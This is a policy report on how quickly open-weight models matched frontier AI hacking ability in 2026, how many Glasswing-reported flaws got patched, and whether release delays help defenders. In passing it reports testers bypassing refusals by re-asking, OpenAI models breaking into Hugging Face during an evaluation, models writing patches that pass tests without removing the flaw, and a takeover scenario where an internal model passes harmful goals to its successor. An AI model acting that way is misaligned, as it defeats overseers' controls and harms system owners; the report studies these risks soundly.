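GLM-5.3's practical results are harder to dismiss. Mozilla sometimes publishes a fix for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that require one click from the victim. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Starting from a published fix is easier than discovering the flaw, but these are real attacks on a widely used product.

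On balance GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview and may not have equalled it.

### What a general score can hide

Most lag estimates use general benchmarks, which can fail to reflect a jump in hacking ability. GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 on Epoch's general index and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. But on AISI's expert hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

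No fixed correction would solve this, because the general lag can overstate or understate the lag in hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch's estimates for 2026 put the hacking lag at six to seven months and the general lag at four, although the two estimates cover different months and may count from different dates.

No lag estimate for biology is as careful as AISI's for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind on both biology and hacking, and that the model refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models in its comparison. A model that answers such questions may not be able to get a novice through the laboratory work, so biosecurity officials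 should be cautious about applying the hacking figures to biological weapons.

Safeguards complicate the comparison further. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without these controls and can often retrain it to stop refusing requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

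Testing a hosted model with its filters on understates what the underlying model can do and makes open models look closer to it than they are, but testing with the filters off overstates what an ordinary customer can get. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI switched the filters off and tested the models on its hardest network so far. Both solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A criminal with a subscription would have to defeat OpenAI's protections to get that performance, whereas with GLM-5.3 they would get nearly all the performance measured in that model's tests.

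### When the model fits on a home computer

The latest general estimate for consumer hardware dates from August 2025, when, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Epoch had not updated the figure by late October 2026. If the same lag held for hacking, a home computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. This date is a guess, because the estimate concerns general performance and small models may do worse on long attacks.

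The best open models are far too large for a home computer. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need 372 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times what a top gaming graphics card has.

A professional attacker, however, can rent time on a server instead of using a home computer. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Consumer hardware matters more for people who lack the skill to set up a server. It also matters because no hosting company could notice what its users were doing.

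### What one company's restraint can still change

An essay in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. The spread of GLM-5.3 supports the first claim over the long run. But a delay of several months still has value, because securing those systems takes time.

Keeping a model from general release might lengthen the delay before rivals catch up by making it harder to copy through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly this way, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond, and the claim remains unproven.

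Government holds do little to slow open-weight releases. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover them, so its 30 days of federal access wouldn't delay the next GLM model.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after leading US models refused to assist. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

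### From Anthropic's finding to a model without effective safeguards

Anthropic made its finding about Mythos Preview between 24 February and 26 March 2026. The time until the public could get an equivalent depends on what counts as one:

| Equivalent | Available | Days from the finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, for an attacker who could defeat its filters | 23 April | 28 to 58 |
| GLM-5.3, if it is close enough | Between 28 August and 17 September | 155 to 205 |
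| A later open-weight model, if GLM-5.3 isn't | After 23 October | More than 211 |

The date range for GLM-5.3 starts with the planned release of its weights and ends on the day CAISI published an assessment of it. GLM-5.3 clearly qualifies as a model without effective safeguards, but GPT-5.5 may not, because there is no public evidence that its filters failed immediately.

The best estimate is therefore that a comparable model without safeguards becomes available five to seven months after the finding, or later if it must fully match Mythos Preview. Defenders outside Anthropic had slightly less time, 143 to 163 days from the announcement on 7 April.

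If the same interval applied to Astra, which OpenAI judged possibly Critical on 6 August, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between 8 January and 27 February 2027. The forecast is weak because it rests on one earlier case, and in October the best open model was still 11 points behind Astra on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

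## Patch records: what defenders finished in the time they had

Software security is the best field for testing how much defenders can do with a warning, because people there count the flaws they find and fix. Approved partners had a Mythos-class model for 63 days before Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By launch day, maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software) had fixed roughly 160 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. By 2 November, they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or 12%.

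Those figures leave out what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, where repairs were probably faster.

### From 37,966 possible flaws to 629 fixes

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals for its open-source work and a ledger with one entry per finding. A Claude model first flags possible flaws, called candidates. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce a candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without that check. The maintainer then writes and releases a patch, and users have to install it.

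| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 27 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures come from the security site Openwall (2026) and from *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. The August figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

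Candidate vulnerabilities pile up because people check them slowly. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) that it had found more than 29,000 and reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers are also short of time, and some asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

The share fixed depends heavily on which numbers one divides:

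- **Marked fixed, out of all candidates:** 217 ÷ 37,966 = 0.6%
- **Marked fixed, out of flaws reported:** 217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) = 4.3%
- **Patched on the dashboard, out of flaws reported:** 629 ÷ 5,087 = 12.4%

VulnCheck leads with the first comparison, which is the least fair because nobody had yet told maintainers about most of those candidates, and some will turn out not to be flaws. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the 4,866 in the second line are flaws that the ledger lists as reported but not as fixed.

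The third figure is the best of the three. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's records, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger, most likely because a flaw gets that status only once Anthropic publishes its details, which can be weeks after the patch.

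Maintainers were patching about three flaws a day both before and after August, which is evidence against VulnCheck's most damaging claim, that fixes have stalled. The ledger gained only 15 fixed entries between the August and November updates, but the dashboard gained 208 patches.

VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 duplicates in the November ledger as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's *own*. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's worry.

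### How low is 12%?

Many reports were recent, so their maintainers had had little time. The ledger held more than twice as many reported flaws in November as in August. A fairer test would take the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May and ask how many had a fix by 2 November, 164 days later. Anthropic hasn't published that number, but it can't be much higher than

629 ÷ 1,596 = 39%,

which would require every known patch to belong to one of those early reports. So even on the kindest reading, about three in five of the early reports had no known fix after more than five months.

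Some of the reports never needed a patch. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without an outside check, at the maintainers' request. Reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggest how many such reports can be wrong. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 of 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. In May, hours of checking left Stenberg with one minor flaw from five "confirmed" Mythos findings.

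Curl's code has had unusually close scrutiny for years, so other projects may have more real flaws left to find. But each false report takes up hours that a maintainer could have spent writing a patch. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service and checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported. That is far above Anthropic's share, though the service covers only 15 projects and KIberblick has an interest in the comparison.

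### Before and after Fable 5

Anthropic published no total for 9 June, but its snapshots on either side set limits. Maintainers had patched at least 97 flaws by then, and at most 421. If they worked at a steady pace between 22 May and 26 August, which are 96 days apart, the total on launch day was

97 + (18 ÷ 96) × (421 − 97) = 158.

About a quarter of the 629 fixes were finished before an ordinary customer could use a Mythos-class model. The true number by launch day may be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for the patch.

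Anthropic's policy gave maintainers the usual 90 days to fix a flaw before the company would publish it. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 6 July, 27 days after Fable 5 launched, so a maintainer could patch the flaw before the deadline and still leave users exposed when the model came out.

In November Anthropic cut the 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that models increasingly find the same flaws independently, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. With a 30-day deadline, the fix for the flaw reported on 7 April would have been due on 7 May, leaving users 33 days to install it before Fable 5.

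If a volunteer misses the deadline for a patch, attackers may learn about a flaw that has no fix. Anthropic says it will agree to longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and will send a suggested patch with its reports where possible.

### Companies fixing their own code

From what is public, the partners' record looks much better. In its May update, Anthropic reported that the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws across the partners' software and open-source code. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

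Mozilla employs Firefox's developers and can send updates straight to users. A volunteer who maintains a compression library in their spare time has neither advantage. Companies can move quickly even with weaker models. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, within three weeks of a new scanning tool's launch. This was over twenty times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard the same day.

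But Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed, either by 9 June or in total. The Firefox figure is one success that Anthropic chose to publish, and other partners may have done much worse.

Microsoft, another partner, publishes monthly totals. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched, it released fixes for 200 flaws, which Constantin (2026), in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*, called a record. The later totals were far larger:

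| Microsoft's monthly update | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | About 100 |
| June 2026 | 200 |
| September 2026 | Nearly 1,000 |
| October 2026 | More than 1,400 |
| November 2026 | 1,093 |

The October total alone was higher than Microsoft's previous annual record of 1,261, set in 2020, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). By 10 November the company had released more than 5,100 fixes in 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

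June's 200 fixes were a record, so the six monthly updates through June contained at most 1,200. At least three quarters of the year's fixes were therefore released after Fable 5. Most of the flaws they fixed were presumably already in Windows and Office, unpatched, when Fable 5 launched.

Microsoft credits language models for the increase, but doesn't say how many of the flaws Mythos found or when. Microsoft may have found the flaws in April and needed months to write and test the patches, or it may have found many of them in the summer with newer models. In the second case, a longer head start with Mythos Preview would have helped less.

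### Why a patch starts a race

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on, and it helps attackers break into the others. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changed lines show where the flaw is. Before the patch, the attacker had to search millions of lines of code for a flaw that might not exist.

AI has made the next step, writing an attack that uses the flaw, much faster. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write one for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has also turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. For a computer that runs the old version, the dangerous period is

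time exposed = time to install − time to write the attack.

A hospital that installs updates after two weeks is never exposed to an attack that takes three weeks to develop, but it is exposed for almost the whole two weeks to one that takes 31 minutes. A single fast result doesn't mean that every flaw is so easy to exploit, and attackers often need a way into the computer before they can use a kernel flaw.

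Hospitals have good reason to delay installing an update. It can break other software, so security teams often test it before installing it everywhere. October's fixes made that job much bigger. At five minutes each, one person would need 117 hours, or about three working weeks, just to read the roughly 1,400 fixes.

In its May update, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average presumably includes only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Installing patches takes longer. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

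Three months is longer than the 63 days that Glasswing's first partners had. Even in a good case, the time runs out quickly:

- **Partner finds a flaw on 7 April:** the patch is ready on 21 April, and users have 49 days to install it before Fable 5.
- **Partner finds a flaw on 20 May:** the patch is ready on 3 June, and users have 6 days.
- **Organisation joins on 2 June:** the patch is ready on 16 June, a week after launch.

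With Astra, the same two weeks would have used up half of the 28 days of public warning.

Publishing less about a flaw gives users a little more time to install the patch. Anthropic currently waits 45 days after a patch before it releases full technical details, and will wait 30 under the new policy. But the patch is already public, and an attacker whose model can work out the flaw from it has less need for those details.

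### Did maintainers fix the important flaws first?

Anthropic hadn't responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on VulnCheck's review by the time the article appeared. Its best answer is in its own May figures, which suggest that maintainers dealt with serious flaws first:

- **High or critical severity:** 75 of 530 reported flaws patched, or 14%
- **Everything else:** 22 of 1,066, or 2%

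If that pattern continued, the overall share understates how much danger the patches removed. One critical flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. Fixing it is probably worth more than fixing dozens of minor crashes. However, part of the difference comes from how the reports were checked. Anthropic had sent most of the less serious reports without an outside check, so more of them may have been wrong.

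Claude and the maintainers also disagree about how severe the flaws are. Of the flaws in the August ledger that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside security firms agree with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of cases. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may recognise that a flaw that looks serious is in code hardly anyone can reach. They may also be tempted to play down flaws in their own work.

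Anthropic can also reasonably defend its secrecy, because publishing the details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that the company expected outsiders to trust it. The ledger is a sensible compromise. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the report, so that anyone can later check that the full report matches it.

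The defence is weaker where Anthropic has missed its own deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November, the company admitted that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

### Few known attacks

VulnCheck found 442 flaws with CVE numbers (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) that it could credit to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers.

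The same number would also fit a successful project, because a flaw counts as unexploited if maintainers fix it and users install the patch before anyone attacks. Nobody can count prevented attacks, and victims don't notice or report every attack that happens.

Attackers use only a small share of flaws, whatever their source. By November, the US government's list of known exploited flaws included 217 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs issued in 2026, or about 0.2%. (The match with the 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger is a coincidence.) Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advised teams to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that had appeared on the list by October. A small hospital could realistically handle that many, but a flaw is listed only after someone has used it in an attack. The faster attackers can write exploits, the more victims there may be before the list is updated.

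The list also shows where Glasswing might help least. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti said that 44% of the year's exploited flaws were in remote-access tools, IT management software and devices at the edge of a network. Some of these products come from companies outside the programme. No patch records cover custom software such as an appointment system that a contractor wrote for one clinic ten years ago, which may have serious flaws that nobody has looked for.

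### Daybreak and patches written by AI

OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers $1 billion in credits for using the company's models, ten times what Anthropic promised Glasswing's partners in April. The credits pay for finding flaws and drafting repairs, but volunteers still have to review those repairs in their spare time. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a ledger like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't calculate how many flaws Daybreak's members have fixed.

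Partners in the programme OpenAI announced in June aim to "Patch the Planet". To patch flaws as fast as they are found, they would need AI to write many of the patches. A test by the password-manager company 1Password suggests that this was still risky with models from the spring. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. They varied the instructions and the amount of help, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did.

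Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes to the flaw and left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. A patch like that can be worse than none, because the maintainer marks the flaw as fixed and stops looking. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But the result is reason to be cautious about totals such as the 2,100 flaws patched with Opus 4.7, which don't show how many repairs were complete.

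For biology, there seems to be no public count of repairs. A useful one might record how many DNA suppliers tightened their screening before a model launched, or how many laboratories could test for an unfamiliar virus. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether a month's notice of a biological capability leads to any extra protection.

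## Models and arguments: would a longer interval give more warning?

Maintainers had fixed few of the reported flaws by launch day, and a longer interval might have let them fix more. But delaying a launch by a month gives the public an extra month of warning only if the company has announced its finding and no rival releases an equivalent model first. Researchers also disagree about whether delay leaves society better prepared.

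### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time society has to prepare for a dangerous AI capability the *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the buffer starts once people can clearly foresee the capability and ends once models that have it are widely available. The summary of her interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Helen Toner*) puts the start a little later, when someone first demonstrates the capability.

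The buffer can be much longer than the time from finding to launch, because it lasts until the capability becomes widely available. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it launched Fable 5, but a comparable open-weight model took 143 to 163 days to appear. Holding Fable 5 back for another 30 days would have extended the 63 days to 93, but the buffer would have stayed the same if Z.ai had still released GLM-5.3 when it did. A company's delay lengthens the buffer only if its own launch would have made the capability widely available or helped rivals copy it.

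Toner's case against long-term restrictions starts from the cost of training. The best models cost more to train every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs only a fixed level of ability. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

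According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. They still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They proposed working on adaptation as well, meaning steps that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread.

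Toner still supports short delays, which make the buffer end later, and better forecasts, which make it start earlier. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for help with known biological threats, and cited the February 2025 system card for Deep Research, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. A biosecurity official who started preparing when that card was published would have had about 140 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, nearly five times as long as OpenAI's explicit forecast gave.

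The buffer could end suddenly if a new technique made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if someone stole a model's weights. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together.

Supporters of strict controls can reply that the buffer is already too short. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, retraining the operators of critical infrastructure and developing a universal flu vaccine, and nobody will develop that vaccine in 163 days. But that doesn't mean controls would add the years needed. For hacking, the arrival of GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that one company's restraint can't add them.

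### How testing can miss a capability

Preparation can't start on time if nobody notices the capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how dangerous capabilities go unnoticed.

Danger can be pictured as a scale from 0 to 10, with each test checking whether an AI system can reach a certain level. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. The paper assumes that a system never passes a test beyond its true ability, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the tests demonstrate level 4, the system may be at 4 or at 7.

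Let y be the system's true level, T the threshold that worries people, and k the sensitivity of the tests. Once y has passed T, and if k is constant,

chance that the tests have revealed it = 1 − e^(−k(y − T)).

When a system is one unit past the threshold, tests with a sensitivity of 2 have an 86% chance of having revealed the crossing, compared with 39% for tests with a sensitivity of 0.5.

In the authors' illustration, the threshold is 5 and AI advances by one unit per time step. The strong tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weak ones after 1.5. Now suppose nobody has designed good tests for levels above 6, so the sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The chance of *never* detecting the crossing, even when the system reaches 10, becomes

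- **Strong tests:** e^(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 9%
- **Weak tests:** e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 41%

If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The formula doesn't include the number of days before launch. An extra month improves the odds only if testers use it to make the tests more sensitive, for example by designing the experiments that Apollo had no time to design for Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating the same weak tests will mostly produce the same answer.

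Bova and colleagues expect competition to weaken testing, because companies put their resources into launching first. Fast progress also gives testers less time to prepare for the next level, and with uneven progress a model can jump past the levels they have prepared for.

A company can also get a warning in time and fail to act on it. Staff facing a deadline may dismiss the first alarming result as a false positive, then design further tests to justify the dismissal. Or the company may report only the risk that remains after safeguards, even if those safeguards are new and unproven.

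The model's numbers are invented, so it can't predict how late a real warning will be. It also leaves out false positives. Developers have often acted because they couldn't rule out a danger, as with Claude Opus 4 and Astra. A company that acts on doubt gets an earlier warning than the model's lower bound would give, but also some false alarms.

### Which defenders a delay helps

The benefit of delay is clearest when approved defenders have the model and attackers don't. For example, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox before Fable 5 launched.

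Restricted access disadvantages defenders outside the programme. Glitchwire's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.5-Cyber as the AI arms race for digital defense* paraphrases OpenAI as arguing that limiting defensive tools to a handful of technology giants leaves hospitals, local governments and small security firms with weaker protection. In May 2026, European finance officials pressed Anthropic to give local organisations access to Mythos, warning that European companies could fall behind American ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*.

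OpenAI offered several levels of access to GPT-5.5. The public got the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got a version that could help them understand unfamiliar code and review patches, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was more permissive but not necessarily more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that the safeguards still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Members also had to protect their accounts against phishing so that criminals couldn't take over their logins.

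Broad access has drawbacks too. Each additional member has an account that an attacker might obtain, and a thousand new users searching the same open-source code would send more reports to volunteers who already can't keep up.

But a hospital needs to know which of its machines are out of date and whether an update will break the appointment system. It doesn't need to search Windows for unknown flaws. Microsoft has to write the update before any hospital can install it, so the best arrangement would give the model to software makers first, and then to the organisations that run the software, with enough time for them to install the repairs before general release. Glasswing followed roughly this order but left the second group too little time.

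### The gap between internal and public models

In its summer 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project advises companies not to delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

A company that holds back a finished model usually keeps improving its next one. If it delays the launch by 60 days while research continues, the public's best model falls 60 days further behind the company's own. The faster research moves, the more that delay widens the gap in ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate. At that speed, a 60-day delay widens the gap as much as a 120-day delay once did.

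The essay is mainly about an AI that takes control for itself or for a small group of people. Before the public sees such a system, the company will have used an earlier one to help build it. If that earlier model has harmful goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to its successor. A safety check just before launch would then come too late. Meanwhile, politicians and outside researchers would base their decisions on weaker models.

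Harm can also happen by accident before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, an incident thezvi discusses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

For misuse by people, the essay's author concedes that delay is good in the near term, but considers its effect unclear over roughly one to five years and probably bad in the long run. The author also concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models well behind the most capable ones, so that defenders always have better tools, but doubts that companies would have the discipline to keep this up. The author fears that society would be less prepared for a sudden release after a long delay than for a series of small steps.

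The author also tentatively thought that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a *global* catastrophe. That risk may have been small, but an early release would have removed the defenders' head start, and a ransomware attack that closes three hospitals is a serious harm even though it doesn't threaten civilisation.

Companies can narrow part of the gap without releasing the model. They can publish a system card early, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Amodei reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and he wants the law to require them at every leading company. Governments would then learn what the internal models can do. But the public still wouldn't get the first-hand experience described as important in the essay, and a town council couldn't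 use the model to check its own systems.

The objection is strongest when a company says nothing during the delay, and weakest when it announces the finding, gives outsiders access and provides the model to defenders. Most capability findings concern misuse, and for those dangers a short delay with these three steps looks better than immediate release. The essay's concession supports that conclusion.

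### Why a six-week delay may buy three days

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued for slowing progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

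This depends on other research continuing. Staff can spend those weeks finding better training methods and running smaller experiments, so the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Delaying Anthropic's next model by six weeks may therefore barely delay the arrival of any given level of ability.

The group has estimated the effect of several other measures:

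| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
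| 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI speeds up sharply | About a year |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the figure for the cap, and the other figures come from Lifland. The waits would have to apply throughout the period of rapid progress, and the longer one would have to apply to every small improvement in a model. The effects of the waits add up because they are repeated, while the pretraining delay happens only once.

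Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They consider this a small gain because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Since they used the group's model, their result doesn't independently confirm its assumptions.

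Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. The figure may also leave out other things Anthropic is doing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it more than the training delay. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer, international slowdown, so readers might suspect it of playing down smaller steps, but it calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

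Two to three days is also compatible with Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial, because he was talking about Anthropic's position in the race with other companies. An estimate of when the capability will exist is more useful to a hospital. But the group's milestones are about automating research and office work, so its estimate isn't a forecast for hacking or biological weapons.

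If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's two pauses are a bad combination by the standard of *Beware delaying public deployment*. One holds back new frontier models from general release with no end date, while the other slows the company's progress by only a few days. The gap between the models Anthropic has and those the public can use could therefore keep growing for as long as the release pause lasts.

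### Slow organisations and fast attackers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. For example, AI might discover a drug in a week, but the clinical trials would still take years. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence.

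The view is partly reassuring, because a new capability doesn't transform a hospital or a power company on the day it launches. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly in high-stakes uses, where regulators and safety rules hold it back. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with the example of a very influential website that had just released an untested update.

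Later events give the reply some support. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are rapidly making AI part of its core functioning, faster than they can guard against the risks.

Criminals also avoid most of the obstacles that slow everyone else. A ransomware gang needs no regulator's approval and doesn't have to keep the victim's appointment system working. Slow organisational change may therefore delay most of AI's benefits but do little to delay an attack. This strengthens the case for resilience, because defenders have to speed up.

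If exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, a hospital that cuts this to two weeks gains about 76 days, compared with the 13 days it gained from the US government's hold on GPT-5.6. The hospital also keeps this improvement for every later model, whichever company or country the model comes from. But cutting the time to two weeks might take a year of work, and delaying a model's release can protect the hospital during that year.

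It is less certain that resilience is still neglected. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston 2026). That is a large sum, but it won't improve resilience until it is spent on practical work such as repairing servers.

### Could forecasts start the warning earlier?

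Defenders could prepare for longer if they acted on a trend instead of waiting for a finding. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time until the target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

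Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and a security team wants to be ready when it reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol included 11 hours and 71 hours, based on the same tests but different ways of treating cheating. The team has about 15 months if the horizon starts at 11 hours, but less than five if it starts at 71.

Expert forecasts have been unstable too. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027. They published quickly and admitted their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the conclusion.

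Some recent forecasts have overestimated the time available, which is the more dangerous error. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released such a model, GPT-5.5, 16 days later. A defender who had planned on six months would have been more than five months late, although OpenAI's filters gave some protection.

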